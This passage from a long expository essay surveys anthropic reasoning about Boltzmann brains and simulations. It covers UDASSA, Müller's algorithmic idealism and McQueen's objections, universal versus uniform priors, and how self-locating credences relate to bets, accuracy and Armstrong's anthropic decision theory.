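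The weights also depend on the choice of computer. A program written for one general-purpose computer will run on another if you add a translator. If the translator takes *c* bits, switching computers can change a weight by a factor of up to about 2^*c*. To overturn the result for Boltzmann brains, the translator would have to be about 10^66 bits long, so any reasonable computer gives the same answer. But two people's addresses may differ in length by only ten or twenty bits, so a different computer can easily reverse which person gets more weight.

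In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007), who invented the rule, called it flawed but useful as a stepping stone. One danger raised in that discussion was that anyone who used the rule would have to deny that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever evidence they saw.

### Müller's patterns without a location

UDASSA gives each observer-moment a weight but contains no rule for which moment comes next. The physicist Markus Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, makes that the central question and gives up the idea that you have a location at all. His theory has two postulates:

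- At any moment you are a *self state*, an abstract pattern that includes your experiences and memories, conscious or not. The pattern may have many physical copies, but you are not any one of them.
- Your next self state is a matter of chance, and its probability is the one that a universal method of prediction would give it.

In Müller's preliminary version, the bit model, a self state is a string of bits that grows one bit at a time, and the universal prior gives the probability of the next bit. He counts a result as a prediction only if it doesn't depend on the choice of computer. He admits that the model is unrealistic, since an observer whose state only grows would never forget anything.

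Such an observer can still expect to find a stable world around them, because a long string with strong regularities will probably continue them. Continuing a pattern takes fewer extra bits than breaking it. Müller proves that for any computable process, there is a probability of at least 2^−K that your experiences will settle into the pattern that this process would produce, where K is the length of the shortest program for it. You should therefore expect to live in what looks like a world with simple laws. Ordinary physics describes that world correctly, although on his view it isn't fundamental.

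Elga's indifference principle assumes that you are one particular duplicate and don't know which. Müller thinks asking which one you are is like asking whether the number five is really the fingers on your left hand or the fingers on your right. You can still ask whether your *next* experiences will be like those of a person on Earth or like those of a brain dissolving in space. He answers that they will almost certainly be like the person's, so you should never bet on a brain-like future, however many brains there are.

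Any particular string of a hundred random bits has a probability of only about 2^−100, but there are about 2^100 such strings, so their combined probability could still be large. It stays small because a program for an orderly world that turns to noise at this exact moment must specify the moment, which makes it longer than a program for a world that stays orderly. In the example of *n* ones in a row, this extra length reduces the probability of a change to about 1/*n*. This makes a change very unlikely for anyone with a lifetime of memories, but doesn't rule it out.

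Müller applies the same rule to copying. Suppose a machine scans you, destroys your body and makes an endless series of copies, each slightly less like you than the one before. You can't divide your credence equally among infinitely many copies, and physics doesn't tell you what to expect. In Müller's theory, the probability of each future depends on how easily it follows from your present state, so the copies don't need equal shares.

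Müller's claims about simulations are more surprising. Suppose a computer on your desk simulates a simple world containing a complex being called Charlie. As long as the program runs without interference, the Charlie on the screen has the experiences that the theory predicts for Charlie's self state. If you then put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house, the simulated Charlie is astonished. But the probabilities for the original self state don't depend on your computer, so the person who was Charlie will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit. Müller calls this simulated Charlie a *probabilistic changeling*. The changeling may be just as conscious and will remember Charlie's life, but is a very unlikely continuation of it.

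Switching the computer off has even less effect. Charlie disappears from your screen but continues to experience the old simulated world, because that world is still the best prediction from Charlie's self state. Müller compares the simulation to a film rather than a zoo, since destroying a film doesn't harm its characters. This applies only to a closed simulation. If outside information keeps entering, the outside world helps explain the inhabitants' experiences, and Müller doesn't claim that switching off the computer would leave them unaffected.

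He therefore rejects the step from "most people like you are simulated" to "you are probably simulated". He sees no difference between living in a perfectly accurate, closed simulation and living in the world it imitates. The question makes sense only if the two would lead to different experiences, such as the Moon suddenly turning into the face of your simulator. When they would, he expects the ordinary future, however many simulations there are. Nobody outside could check any of this. If you switch off Charlie's world, your screen goes blank whether Charlie continues or not, so the case for continuing rests entirely on the second postulate.

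### McQueen's objections

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen believes in an external world and doubts that the theory is coherent. In July 2026 he and Müller published *Realism about the external world*, a structured debate that the two opponents wrote together as an "adversarial collaboration". The paper concentrates on two problems.

McQueen first asks what the probabilities are probabilities of. Müller's postulate is that "you" move from one state to another, so McQueen considers two accounts of what "you" could be, both from Derek Parfit. On the first, a self is a separate thing, like a soul, that jumps between states. There would then be a definite number of selves, which Müller needs to deny. If a relative of yours jumped to a brain-like state by bad luck, you would keep talking to a body with nobody in it. If surgeons put the two halves of your brain into two bodies, you could jump into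 only one of them, and no test could show which.

On the other account, a self is a chain of closely connected states. McQueen argues that Parfit's chains depend on a physical world, where a continuous body links one moment to the next. Müller's states have no such links. Different states follow from your present one if you read the next sentence, reread this one, or throw the page away, and all three exist in the same abstract way. Defining a self as the chain of most probable transitions would mean that nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone.

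Müller replies that physicists use quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. He takes "what will happen to me next?" as a basic question and doesn't try to define "me". He illustrates this with Alice, who is duplicated *n* times in succession. This produces 2^*n* conscious people who all remember being her, and none of them is the one true Alice. She can use the theory to work out how strongly to expect each of their experiences. Some of the 2^*n* will see things so unusual that they reject the theory, but Müller says Alice is very unlikely to end up as one of them.

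This last step uses the idea that McQueen asked Müller to explain. If all 2^*n* people are equally real and equally conscious, it isn't clear what it means for Alice to be unlikely to end up as some of them. Many-worlds quantum mechanics has a similar problem, but its supporters can point to experiments. Müller concedes that nobody can repeat his private experiments many times and compare the results with other people, so he agrees that the meaning of the probabilities needs more work.

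McQueen's other objection is to the Boltzmann brain argument itself. Müller's self state includes everything in your brain, not only what you are conscious of. In one of his examples, an insect crawls towards the edge of a table. Its nervous system may contain signs of the edge that it isn't aware of, and these make a fall predictable. McQueen suggests that the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might similarly contain traces of the surrounding chaos. Its dissolution would then be predictable from its state, and Müller's rule would give that future a high probability. You could be in such a state without knowing it. Leaving the traces out of the definition of a self state would solve the problem, but McQueen thinks this would be ad hoc.

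Müller answers that a brain formed by chance carries almost no information about its surroundings, in either its conscious or its unconscious parts, because the most likely fluctuations that produce your self state are as disordered as possible in every other respect. He grants that McQueen's conclusion would follow if the traces existed, but argues that nearly all Boltzmann brains have none.

Müller is relying on what most Boltzmann brains are like, which is an odd argument for someone who holds that their numbers are irrelevant. His theory needs a rule for someone who knows only the conscious part of their state and has to guess the rest. The universal prior might supply one, because traces of chaos would make the whole state harder to describe, but the published theory doesn't include such a rule. In their joint conclusion, the two authors agree that this is an open problem that existing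 work on the theory had not discussed enough. They also agree that Müller's reply shows that counting Boltzmann brains does not by itself make it reasonable to believe you are one. Neither thinks the exchange requires changing the two postulates.

### Uniform priors without any brains

Hutter returned to the subject in September 2026. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) write mainly about machine learning, but in an appendix they apply their argument to Boltzmann brains. They claim that the sceptical problem comes from a bad prior and would arise even in a universe with no brains in it.

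Their starting point is that someone who treats all possibilities as equally likely can't learn. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number from 0 to 18 to each number from 0 to 18, and you learn that it assigns 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it assigns 0 to 0. But 19^16 possible rules fit the data, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. If you began with equal credence in all the rules, you learn nothing from the three observations about what the rule assigns to 0.

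The appendix applies this to the whole universe in four stages, and each gives you more help than the last:

1. You know nothing. Every future sequence of observations is equally likely, and almost all of them are noise, so you should expect the order around you to dissolve at once.
2. You know the laws of physics and give equal credence to every state of the universe. Your belief then matches the universe's final equilibrium, and since the laws leave that distribution unchanged, it stays there.
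3. You can even rewrite the laws, provided that entropy never falls. To record anything about your surroundings you must first clear some memory, which means moving its disorder somewhere that you know to be orderly. With a uniform prior you don't know of any such place.
4. You start with a gigabyte of memory in a known state, mostly zeros. You can now make some records, but your belief can never be more than a gigabyte away from equilibrium. In physical units this is less than 10^−13 joules per kelvin, far too little to justify believing in a planet.

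Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst would object to the second stage because a Boltzmann brain could never have learned the laws. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that extra knowledge shouldn't make anyone worse off. They conclude that the prior must favour some possibilities over others, and they recommend the universal prior. They say that with this prior, even someone who knows that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains will reason as an ordinary observer, so cosmologists have no reason to reject a model for containing too many Boltzmann brains.

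The four stages make a strong case against a uniform prior over *states of the universe*. Indifference among duplicates is a different principle, because it applies only within one world. You could use the universal prior to choose a theory and still divide your credence equally among your duplicates within it, and a brain-dominated theory would then be as troublesome as before. To avoid this, you also have to weight locations by description length, as UDASSA does, or give up locations, as Müller does. The appendix cites Hutter's and Müller's earlier work for this step and gives no separate argument for it.

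Ebtekar and colleagues accept that "simple" has no absolute meaning, because a suitable choice of computer can give the strings of any fixed length almost any probabilities. They propose measuring description length from an *information vantage point*, meaning a computer with access to everything the reasoner already has on record. They prove that another method can predict much better than this one only if it already contains information about the answer that the reasoner lacks. This removes much of the arbitrariness from using description length for prediction. The method is awkward for weighting observers, though, because two people with different records could give the same observer different weights.

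### Simulators who choose their address

Under the universal prior, simulated people don't automatically win by being numerous. In Theory S, a billion of them share your evidence with 1,000 ordinary people. Suppose a program needs 10 bits to pick out one of the ordinary people. To pick out a simulated one, it needs 10 bits to find the simulators' computer and then 30 to choose among the billion. The total weights are:

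ordinary: 1,000 × 2^−10 ≈ 1

simulated: 1 billion × 2^−40 ≈ 0.001

You are then about 99.9% likely to be ordinary, even though simulated people outnumber ordinary ones by a million to one. If the computer were easier to find than the ordinary people, you would probably be simulated.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has worked on similar ideas about the universal prior, worries that simulators could bring this about on purpose. Some simple laws may lead to civilizations with enormous computing power. Such a civilization could work out which places in its own world the shortest programs would point to, and produce experiences like yours there. The universal prior depends on a program's length but not its running time, so a simulation doesn't get less weight for needing more computation. The simulators would have a motive, because they could influence anyone who used the universal prior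 to make decisions.

An invented example shows how much the relative weights depend on the length of the pointer. Suppose the simulators' laws are as short as ours, and they run the lives of 100 billion people in a place that takes only 100 bits to specify. Choosing one of those people takes another 37 bits, for a total of 137. If your ordinary address takes 800 bits, your simulated copy outweighs you by a factor of 2^663, or about 10^200. If it takes only Hutter's 111 bits, you outweigh the copy by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million.

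Christiano's worry also affects Müller's prediction that you will probably never see signs of a simulation. Müller relies on the idea that sudden changes take many extra bits to describe, because a program has to specify when they happen. But if simulators follow a plan, the laws of their world already determine when they interfere, so the program needs no extra bits to specify the moment. Their world might then be among the shortest explanations of everything you have seen so far. Boltzmann brains don't raise this problem, because no one decides where they form.

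## Should these rules be judged by accuracy, by bets or by actions?

Müller's rule and Elga's indifference principle give opposite answers about what someone with many Boltzmann duplicates should expect to see next. We could settle an ordinary disagreement about probabilities by keeping a record. If it rains on about 70% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the forecasts are good. An outsider could in principle examine a universe like the one in Theory B and confirm that half the observers with your evidence are brains. But the outsider could not record how often *you* were a brain, because from outside there are 2,000 observers and no further fact about which of them is you.

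### Predictions that only you can check

Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, give the example of Freya, who is about to enter a machine that duplicates people. One copy will wake in a blue room and the other in a green one, and Freya wonders which colour she will see. Classical physics describes everything that will happen without giving her a probability. If a thousand people go through the machine, observers outside will count a thousand copies in blue rooms and a thousand in green. That count is equally consistent with Freya having had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of seeing green.

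Her colleague Wigner could go through the machine himself and take notes. If he did this ten times, with the machine duplicating every copy each time, there would be 1,024 Wigners. One would have seen only blue rooms, and 252 would have seen each colour five times. To get a single answer from these notes, he would have to decide how much weight each Wigner deserves, which is what he wanted to find out. Hartle and Srednicki's proposal to test a theory together with an assumption about which copy we are has the same problem, because different copies would test it against different notes.

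Jones and Müller distinguish public predictions, which outside observers can check together, from private ones, which only the person concerned can check. A private prediction can still fail. If you expect a blue room and see a green one, you have learned something, though nobody else can confirm that the surprise was yours. Müller thinks such predictions can be right or wrong about what McQueen and Müller call "objective but private chances".

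Jones and Müller apply this to Boltzmann brains by replacing the question "Am I a Boltzmann brain?" with "Will I soon see what a Boltzmann brain would see?", such as the cosmic background radiation giving way to random heat. You would know the answer within minutes, if you survived. But physics gives only the probability that some copy of you will see this, not the probability that you will. They conclude that cosmologists must add a rule that physics does not supply, such as indifference, before they can reject a model on the grounds that Boltzmann brains dominate it.

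*Against Self-Location* explains why more repetitions would not help. To find out how often the same person ends up in a blue room, you would need a way to identify that person from one trial to the next. But then both you and an outsider could ask which room that person will be in. The experiment would have an ordinary public outcome, and you would no longer learn anything from it about purely self-locating uncertainty.

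When the cloning experiment that Azhar and colleagues proposed is repeated, almost all the clones end up making money by betting as indifference recommends. Anyone can verify this fact about the group, but a clone who wants to make money personally must also assume that they are probably like most of the group. In *Anthropic Reasoning and Perspective-Based Arguments*, a pseudonymous forum discussion, dadadarren (2020) denies that anyone is entitled to this assumption. On this view, a purely self-interested person has no rational choice in such cases. There is a rational choice only if everyone in the group follows the same rule and aims at the group's combined interest. Even then, the relevant number is the probability that a randomly chosen observer is simulated, not the probability that "I" am.

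### One ticket at several prices

We can see how much depends on the group's aim by offering a bet in the toy comparison. Everyone with your evidence may pay *p* for a ticket that is worth 1 if Theory B is true and nothing if Theory A is true. Because these people share all their evidence, we can assume that they all make the same choice. Theories A and B start with equal credence. On A, 1,000 people buy tickets and lose. On B, 2,000 observers buy tickets and win. The price at which the expected total profit is zero is given by:

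1/2 × 1,000 × (−*p*) + 1/2 × 2,000 × (1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = 2/3

This equals the credence in Theory B that SIA recommends. If we average the profit over the ticket holders in each world instead, the number of winners no longer matters:

1/2 × (−*p*) + 1/2 × (1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = 1/2

We could also average gains and losses over all observers in each world, including the disordered brains, who buy nothing. A gain on Theory B is then spread over a billion observers, and a loss on Theory A over 1,000. The table also gives the prices for a similar ticket on Theory S.

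| Standard of success | Price of a ticket on B against A | Price of a ticket on S against A | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit | 2/3 | 0.999999 | SIA |
| Average profit among those with your evidence | 1/2 | 1/2 | SSA, only duplicates in the class |
| Average profit among all observers | 0.000002 | 1/2 | SSA, all observers in the class |

Each rule therefore gives the best bets by its own standard, so we have to choose a standard before we can use bets to choose between the rules.

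The third price also depends on observers who have nothing to do with the bet. If both theories contained another quadrillion observers without your evidence, a billion brains would hardly change the total population. Twice as many winners would then produce about twice the average gain, and the price on B would rise from two in a million to about 2/3. Distant observers had a similar effect on the argument about lizards at Tau Ceti.

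The first price assumes that a brain's winnings matter as much as a person's. But brains would dissolve before they could spend a prize. If we leave them out for that reason, each theory has 1,000 ticket holders, and the total standard also gives a price of 1/2. More generally, if a brain's profit counts for a fraction *w* of a person's, the price equals the credence an SIA supporter would have in Theory B if they gave each duplicate brain a weight of *w* as someone they could be. Someone who watched you bet could not tell whether you doubted that you were a brain or didn't care what brains won. This fits the view in *Against Self-Location* that self-locating credences encode our aims.

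If Theory B had a trillion brains, the price under the total standard would be 99.9%. On Theory A, each of the 1,000 ordinary people would then lose nearly the whole stake. On Theory B, each would gain only a thousandth of a unit, and the rest of the profit would go to brains that could not use it. The policy does well by the total standard but is terrible for the ordinary people.

Bets count against judging a rule by average profit among people who got the same evidence. In Dorr and Arntzenius's Measuring a Parameter, a reading of 34.31 is 50 times as common if the first theory is true as it is if the second is. Suppose everyone with that reading is offered a ticket that pays out if the first theory is true. Judged by total profit, or by average profit among all observers, the fair price is 50/51 of the payout, or 98%. Judged by average profit among those who got the reading, it is 1/2,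 however accurate the experiment was. Anyone who wants experiments to guide their bets in a very large world should reject that last standard or choose the group before the results come in. If the group is everyone about to do the experiment, average profit also gives a fair price of 98%.

Total profit can still make two well-informed people disagree about the same coin. In another of Jones and Müller's thought experiments, Freya and Wigner fall asleep in a laboratory, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a machine duplicates Freya but not Wigner. Each person who wakes may pay 66 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin landed heads. Imagine 100 such laboratories, half with heads:

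- Freya's 100 copies in the heads laboratories gain 34 cents each, and the 50 in the tails laboratories lose 66 cents each. Together they make a dollar.
- Fifty Wigners gain 34 cents and 50 lose 66 cents. Together they lose 16 dollars.

Judged by total profit, Freya should buy the ticket and Wigner should refuse, although both know the same things about the experiment. Jones and Müller prove that this conflict follows from indifference and one other assumption, that being told which of several copies you are makes no difference if all the copies face the same procedure. If you accept both, you must give up the principle that people with the same information and the same theory should agree. But if Freya averages her copies' profit within each laboratory, her fair price falls to 50 cents, the same as Wigner's.

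### Accuracy in place of profit

Perhaps beliefs should aim at truth, and money is the wrong test. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, judge credences by their inaccuracy, which is the square of a credence's distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.8 in a true claim has an inaccuracy of 0.04. Under this measure, people minimize their expected inaccuracy by reporting their real credence.

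The main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday, and then give her a drug that makes her forget waking. They toss a fair coin, and if it lands tails they wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. SIA implies that her credence in heads should be 1/3, while SSA implies 1/2 if the reference class is her own wakings.

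If the coin lands tails, Beauty holds the same credence twice, so we can either add the two inaccuracies or average them. With a credence of 1/3, her expected total inaccuracy is:

1/2 × (2/3)² + 1/2 × [(1/3)² + (1/3)²] = 1/3

| Credence in heads | Expected total inaccuracy | Expected average inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

A credence of 1/3 gives the lowest total inaccuracy, and a credence of 1/2 gives the lowest average. In the toy comparison, the total is lowest if everyone with your evidence has credence 2/3 in Theory B, and the average within each world is lowest if they have credence 1/2. These numbers match the ticket prices. Measuring accuracy instead of money therefore still requires choosing between the total and the average.

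*Sleeping Beauty*, a 2025 forum post, extends the result from squared error to every measure of inaccuracy that rewards honesty in the same way. The post also averages inaccuracy over all of Beauty's wakings in a series of experiments that she cannot tell apart. The best credence in heads is then 1/2 for one experiment and 5/12 for two, and it approaches 1/3 as the series gets longer, so an average over a large enough population again behaves like a total.

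Kierland and Monton think that credences of 1/2 and 1/3 are both reasonable for Sleeping Beauty, because both wakings belong to her and she may care about being right each time. If the coin instead decides whether God creates a duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate Earth, they think she should minimize average inaccuracy and keep her credence at 1/2. The duplicate is another person, and they argue that Beauty should not make her own beliefs less accurate to improve someone else's.

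They also argue that the other answer has a strange consequence. Suppose you give a tiny credence to the hypothesis that the world splits into a billion copies every second. If more duplicates always make a hypothesis more likely, your credence should grow every second until you are almost certain of it. The same objection would apply to Boltzmann duplicates, which are also other people, so they would not make Theory B more likely.

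But minimizing average inaccuracy is the best way to make *your own* beliefs accurate only if having more duplicates does not make a world more likely to be yours. Someone who accepts SIA thinks it does, so they would give the world with a duplicate a weight of 2/3 when estimating their own inaccuracy. A credence of 1/3 in heads would then minimize that estimate. Kierland and Monton's argument from concern for one's own accuracy therefore assumes part of its conclusion.

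They accept that ethical reasons can favor a different credence. Suppose Beauty and any duplicate will each suffer pain in proportion to their inaccuracy. If Beauty wants as little pain in the world as possible, she has a reason to plan for a credence of 1/3, even though she thinks 1/2 is the right one.

### Choosing a policy without a self-locating probability

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives up the search for the right probability. He argues that the usual reasons for having probabilities fail here. Long-run frequencies differ depending on whether you count wakings or experiments. People without consistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but applying this argument to several copies requires knowing how much they value one another's money.

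His anthropic decision theory uses only what an outsider would accept: the chances of the coin, the possible outcomes and what the people involved want. He then asks which policy Beauty would choose for everyone in her position before the experiment starts. Each time she wakes, she may buy a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of *x*, the policy of buying has an expected total value of:

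1/2 × 2 × (1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

If she cares about the total, she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares about the average for her copies, the value is 1/2 − *x*, and she should buy below 50 pence. In either case, she has not assigned any probability to it being Monday.

The best price varies with what she cares about:

| What Beauty cares about | Highest price she should pay |
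|---|---|
| Everyone's total welfare | 67 pence |
| The average welfare of her copies | 50 pence |
| The average welfare of her copies and ten other people | 65 pence |
| Only the body she now has | 67 pence |
| Only herself, counting as herself any single copy who exists | 50 pence |

In the last two rows, a machine creates one of two identical women if the coin lands heads and both if it lands tails. Both women are selfish, but they disagree about what selfishness means. A woman who cares only about her own body neither gains nor loses in a world that contains only the other woman. She therefore loses money in half the heads cases but wins in every tails case, which makes the ticket worth more to her.

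Armstrong extends the theory to people who are not exact copies. Their decisions become linked if they all accept a claim such as "we will make the same choice" and accepting it leads them to choose in a way that makes it true. He leaves open how people with different interests should divide the benefits.

The theory attributes the presumptuous philosopher's bet to a particular aim. If the larger universe exists, a trillion times as many people win the bet, so someone who wants the greatest total profit should accept very poor odds. Someone who wants the greatest average profit should treat the theories as equally likely. The bet can be just as extreme as before, but it now reflects the philosopher's ethics rather than a claim to know physics without experiments. Cosmological theories, unlike coin tosses, have no known chances, so the user must still supply the initial credences.

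Combining a policy for the whole group with SIA can produce a mistake. In the toy comparison, someone might use SIA's credence of 2/3 in Theory B and *also* count the total profit of everyone who makes the same choice:

2/3 × 2,000 × (1 − *p*) + 1/3 × 1,000 × (−*p*) = 0, so *p* = 4/5

This counts the extra observers in B twice. Before the tickets went on sale, anyone maximizing total profit would have set the limit at 2/3. At a price of 4/5, the group expects to lose 200 units. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies whether people who consider only what their own choice causes can adjust their self-locating beliefs so that they follow the policy they would have chosen in advance. In the ticket example, they can do this by using SIA and considering only their own profit, which gives a limit of 2/3.

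Armstrong also claims an advantage in infinite worlds, where SIA and SSA break down. His theory still works if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, or if there are only finitely many options. But someone who adds up the welfare of infinitely many people accepts no such limit, so infinite populations cause the same trouble for their ethics as for SIA.

### Yudkowsky's red room

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argued in the blog post *Forcing Anthropics* that you can't refuse to draw conclusions from who you are. Suppose someone looks up a binary digit of pi that neither of you knows. If it is 1, they create a billion copies of you in green rooms and one in a red room. If it is 0, they swap the two numbers. You then wake in a red room.

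Yudkowsky sees only two coherent answers. Either you are now a billion to one confident that the digit is 0, or you are still 50% confident, because a copy of you was certain to wake in a red room whatever the digit was. He asks anyone who answers 50%, "why don't you believe you're a Boltzmann brain?"

The hypothesis that a process generates every possible experience at random is simple, and such a process would certainly produce your present experience somewhere. Almost all its experiences would be chaotic, but if you don't find it surprising to be the only copy in a red room, you can't object that your orderly experience would be surprising. If you accepted this hypothesis, you would also have to expect chaos from one moment to the next. A friend who kept predicting that the sky would not turn into green pumpkins and explode would be right every time without ever changing your mind. Yudkowsky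 finds this belief intolerable, though not contradictory. He admits that he can't say what makes one process more real than another, or what counts as someone he might have been, and promises to argue the next day that the answer must be 50% after all.

One reader doubted that the random process is a simple explanation, since a short description of it doesn't shorten the description of what you see. Hutter makes the same point about useless theories of everything. Another reader turned the question about the red room into a bet. Every copy has $1,000, and those in red rooms can bet it all on the digit being 0, for a prize of $1,001. If the digit is 0, a billion copies gain a dollar each. If it is 1, one copy loses $1,000. Averaged over all the copies, the bet offers a possible gain of about a dollar against a possible loss of a millionth of a dollar.

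You can therefore keep a 50% credence about the digit of pi and still accept the bet, as long as you care about the other copies. Taking the same bet alone, with equal chances of losing $1,000 and winning $1, would be foolish. The policy gives the result that Yudkowsky wanted from the probability. But it doesn't determine what the person in the red room should expect when they look up the digit, and his question about Boltzmann brains was about what to expect.

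### When your choices would change nothing

You might answer Yudkowsky by saying that it makes no practical difference. One of his readers wrote of Boltzmann brains that "rationality is wasted on them". In the blog post *Boltzmann brain decision theory*, Armstrong puts this argument into the usual framework of expected value. Let *q* be your credence that you are a brain at this moment. For any action:

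value = (1 − *q*) × (its effects if you are ordinary) + *q* × (its effects if you are a brain)

If you are a brain that lasts a few seconds, nothing you do has much effect on the world, so the second term is almost the same for every action. Suppose revising for an exam is worth 10 units to an ordinary person and watching television is worth 4. If *q* is 99.9%, the two choices are worth 0.01 and 0.004. Revising is still better by the same ratio, as it is for any *q* below 1, so you can act as an ordinary person would without deciding how likely it is that you are one.

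*Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?* (2010) recalls David Hume's similar reply to scepticism, that we can't prove the external world exists but must act as though it does. The argument from negligible stakes gives a reason to do so in this case. Hume's advice alone would not be enough, because most of your duplicates may be Boltzmann brains in the external world that physics describes.

The shortcut has limits even for brains, because an experience that is good right now is good for a brain too. If *q* were 99.9%, 1 unit of pleasure this second would be worth 1, while 100 units next year would be worth only 0.1. Someone who took *q* seriously would have a reason to enjoy the present moment, at least if a brain had time to enjoy it. Armstrong also warns that chance could produce whole simulations, whose inhabitants might live long enough for their choices to matter.

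In *Boltzmann brain decision theory*, Armstrong also argues against trying to be happy all the time so that your Boltzmann duplicates will be happy too. Chance has produced both happy and sad brains, and your mood has no effect on how many there are of each. Cheering up only makes the happy ones your duplicates instead of the sad ones. *Momentism ethics for Boltzmann brains* argues instead that countless similar brains may make the same decision as you, so the stakes could be enormous. This would be plausible for brains that work out each thought from the last, since they would follow the same reasoning as you, but it is much less plausible for a brain that forms with its decision already in place.

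For simulated people, the shortcut is much weaker. *The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar*, a reply to Yudkowsky, sets side by side the claims that nothing you do would matter if you were a brain in a jar, a simulated person or a Boltzmann brain. But if a simulation contains other conscious people, you can help or hurt them, and the effects may last for decades. Many choices, such as whether to be kind to a neighbour, would be the same whether or not you are simulated. Others depend on how likely you are to be simulated and on what the simulators intend. Suppose you can spend £100 now or have £200 in thirty years, and you are 99% confident of being simulated. If you expect 60% of simulations to end before then, the savings are worth only about £81, so you should spend the money now, while an ordinary person with the same tastes should save it.

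### What a good policy leaves open

If your parachute is probably broken, you should still pull the cord, because pulling it matters only if the parachute works. But this gives you no reason to think that it works. Similarly, the argument from negligible stakes can justify acting as an ordinary person but can't show that you are one. The argument also doesn't count against brain-dominated cosmology, since the price of a ticket on Theory B was still 1/2 when we left the brains out of the calculation.

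*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects more broadly to judging beliefs by the decisions they lead to. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts what your choice indicates about other people's choices, and combining it with SIA or similar rules can lead to the kind of double counting that gave a price of 4/5. Critics treat this as a reason to give up those rules. The post replies that SIA and SSA have their own justification as rules for belief, and that good beliefs need not be the ones that work well with a particular decision theory. If the combination gives bad results, the fault may lie in the decision theory.

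Armstrong could answer that self-locating probabilities add nothing once you know what to do in every possible case. Jones and Müller disagree, because people also want to know what will happen to them when they can't do anything about it. Suppose Freya's machine will make ten copies of her, and one of them will wake in severe pain. Under indifference, she should expect the pain with probability 1/10. Anthropic decision theory could determine how much she should pay in advance for a painkiller, given how much she cares about each copy. But if no painkiller exists and she can't leave, it doesn't determine how afraid she should be.
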